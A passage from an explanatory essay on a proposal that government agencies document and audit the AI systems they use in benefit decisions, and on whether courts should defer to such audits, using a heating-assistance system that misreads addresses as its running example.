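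Under the proposal, an agency would keep a dossier on each AI system it used in a decision, documenting its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. If an update effectively changed the rule the system applies, the agency would have to go through a new legal procedure. For example, if a new version of the heating system began counting a lodger's savings as the applicant's, it would change who qualifies, even if nobody had edited the regulations. Finally, courts would defer to an agency because it had audited its AI against set standards of quality, fairness and accuracy, and no longer simply because it was expert. Caputo calls this "deference to audit".

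This would give agencies a reason to keep records that outsiders can test. Caputo also expects it to reduce their total burden, because an agency can use one evaluation of a system in thousands of decisions. The effect on cases like Allen's depends on what the audit measures. Suppose auditors compare 10,000 of the heating system's decisions with the correct results and find that 98% match. Every refusal that was right despite a misread address would count as a success, so the agency would earn deference while the fault went undetected. To find the fault, auditors would have to check the reasons in a sample of correct decisions, or replay those decisions with altered addresses.

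Even a good audit describes the system as a whole. It might show that the system reads addresses correctly in 99% of cases, but Allen is in the other 1%, and *Chenery* entitles her to a decision on the reasons in her own case. A court should therefore treat the audit as evidence of how likely such errors are, and check her log entry to see whether one occurred. The dossier Caputo describes would identify the system version but might not contain the letterhead that the system misread.

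Audits may also be no easier for judges to follow than the expertise they are meant to replace. Caputo quotes Justice John Paul Stevens on a technical pollution case: "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." A judge faced with a long statistical evaluation might also defer to the agency, and agencies could learn to produce audits that look thorough. Caputo answers that AI could help courts question large records directly, and that auditing methods will improve along with the technology. Courts would then rely on a second AI system to examine the first, and someone would have to check the second system too.
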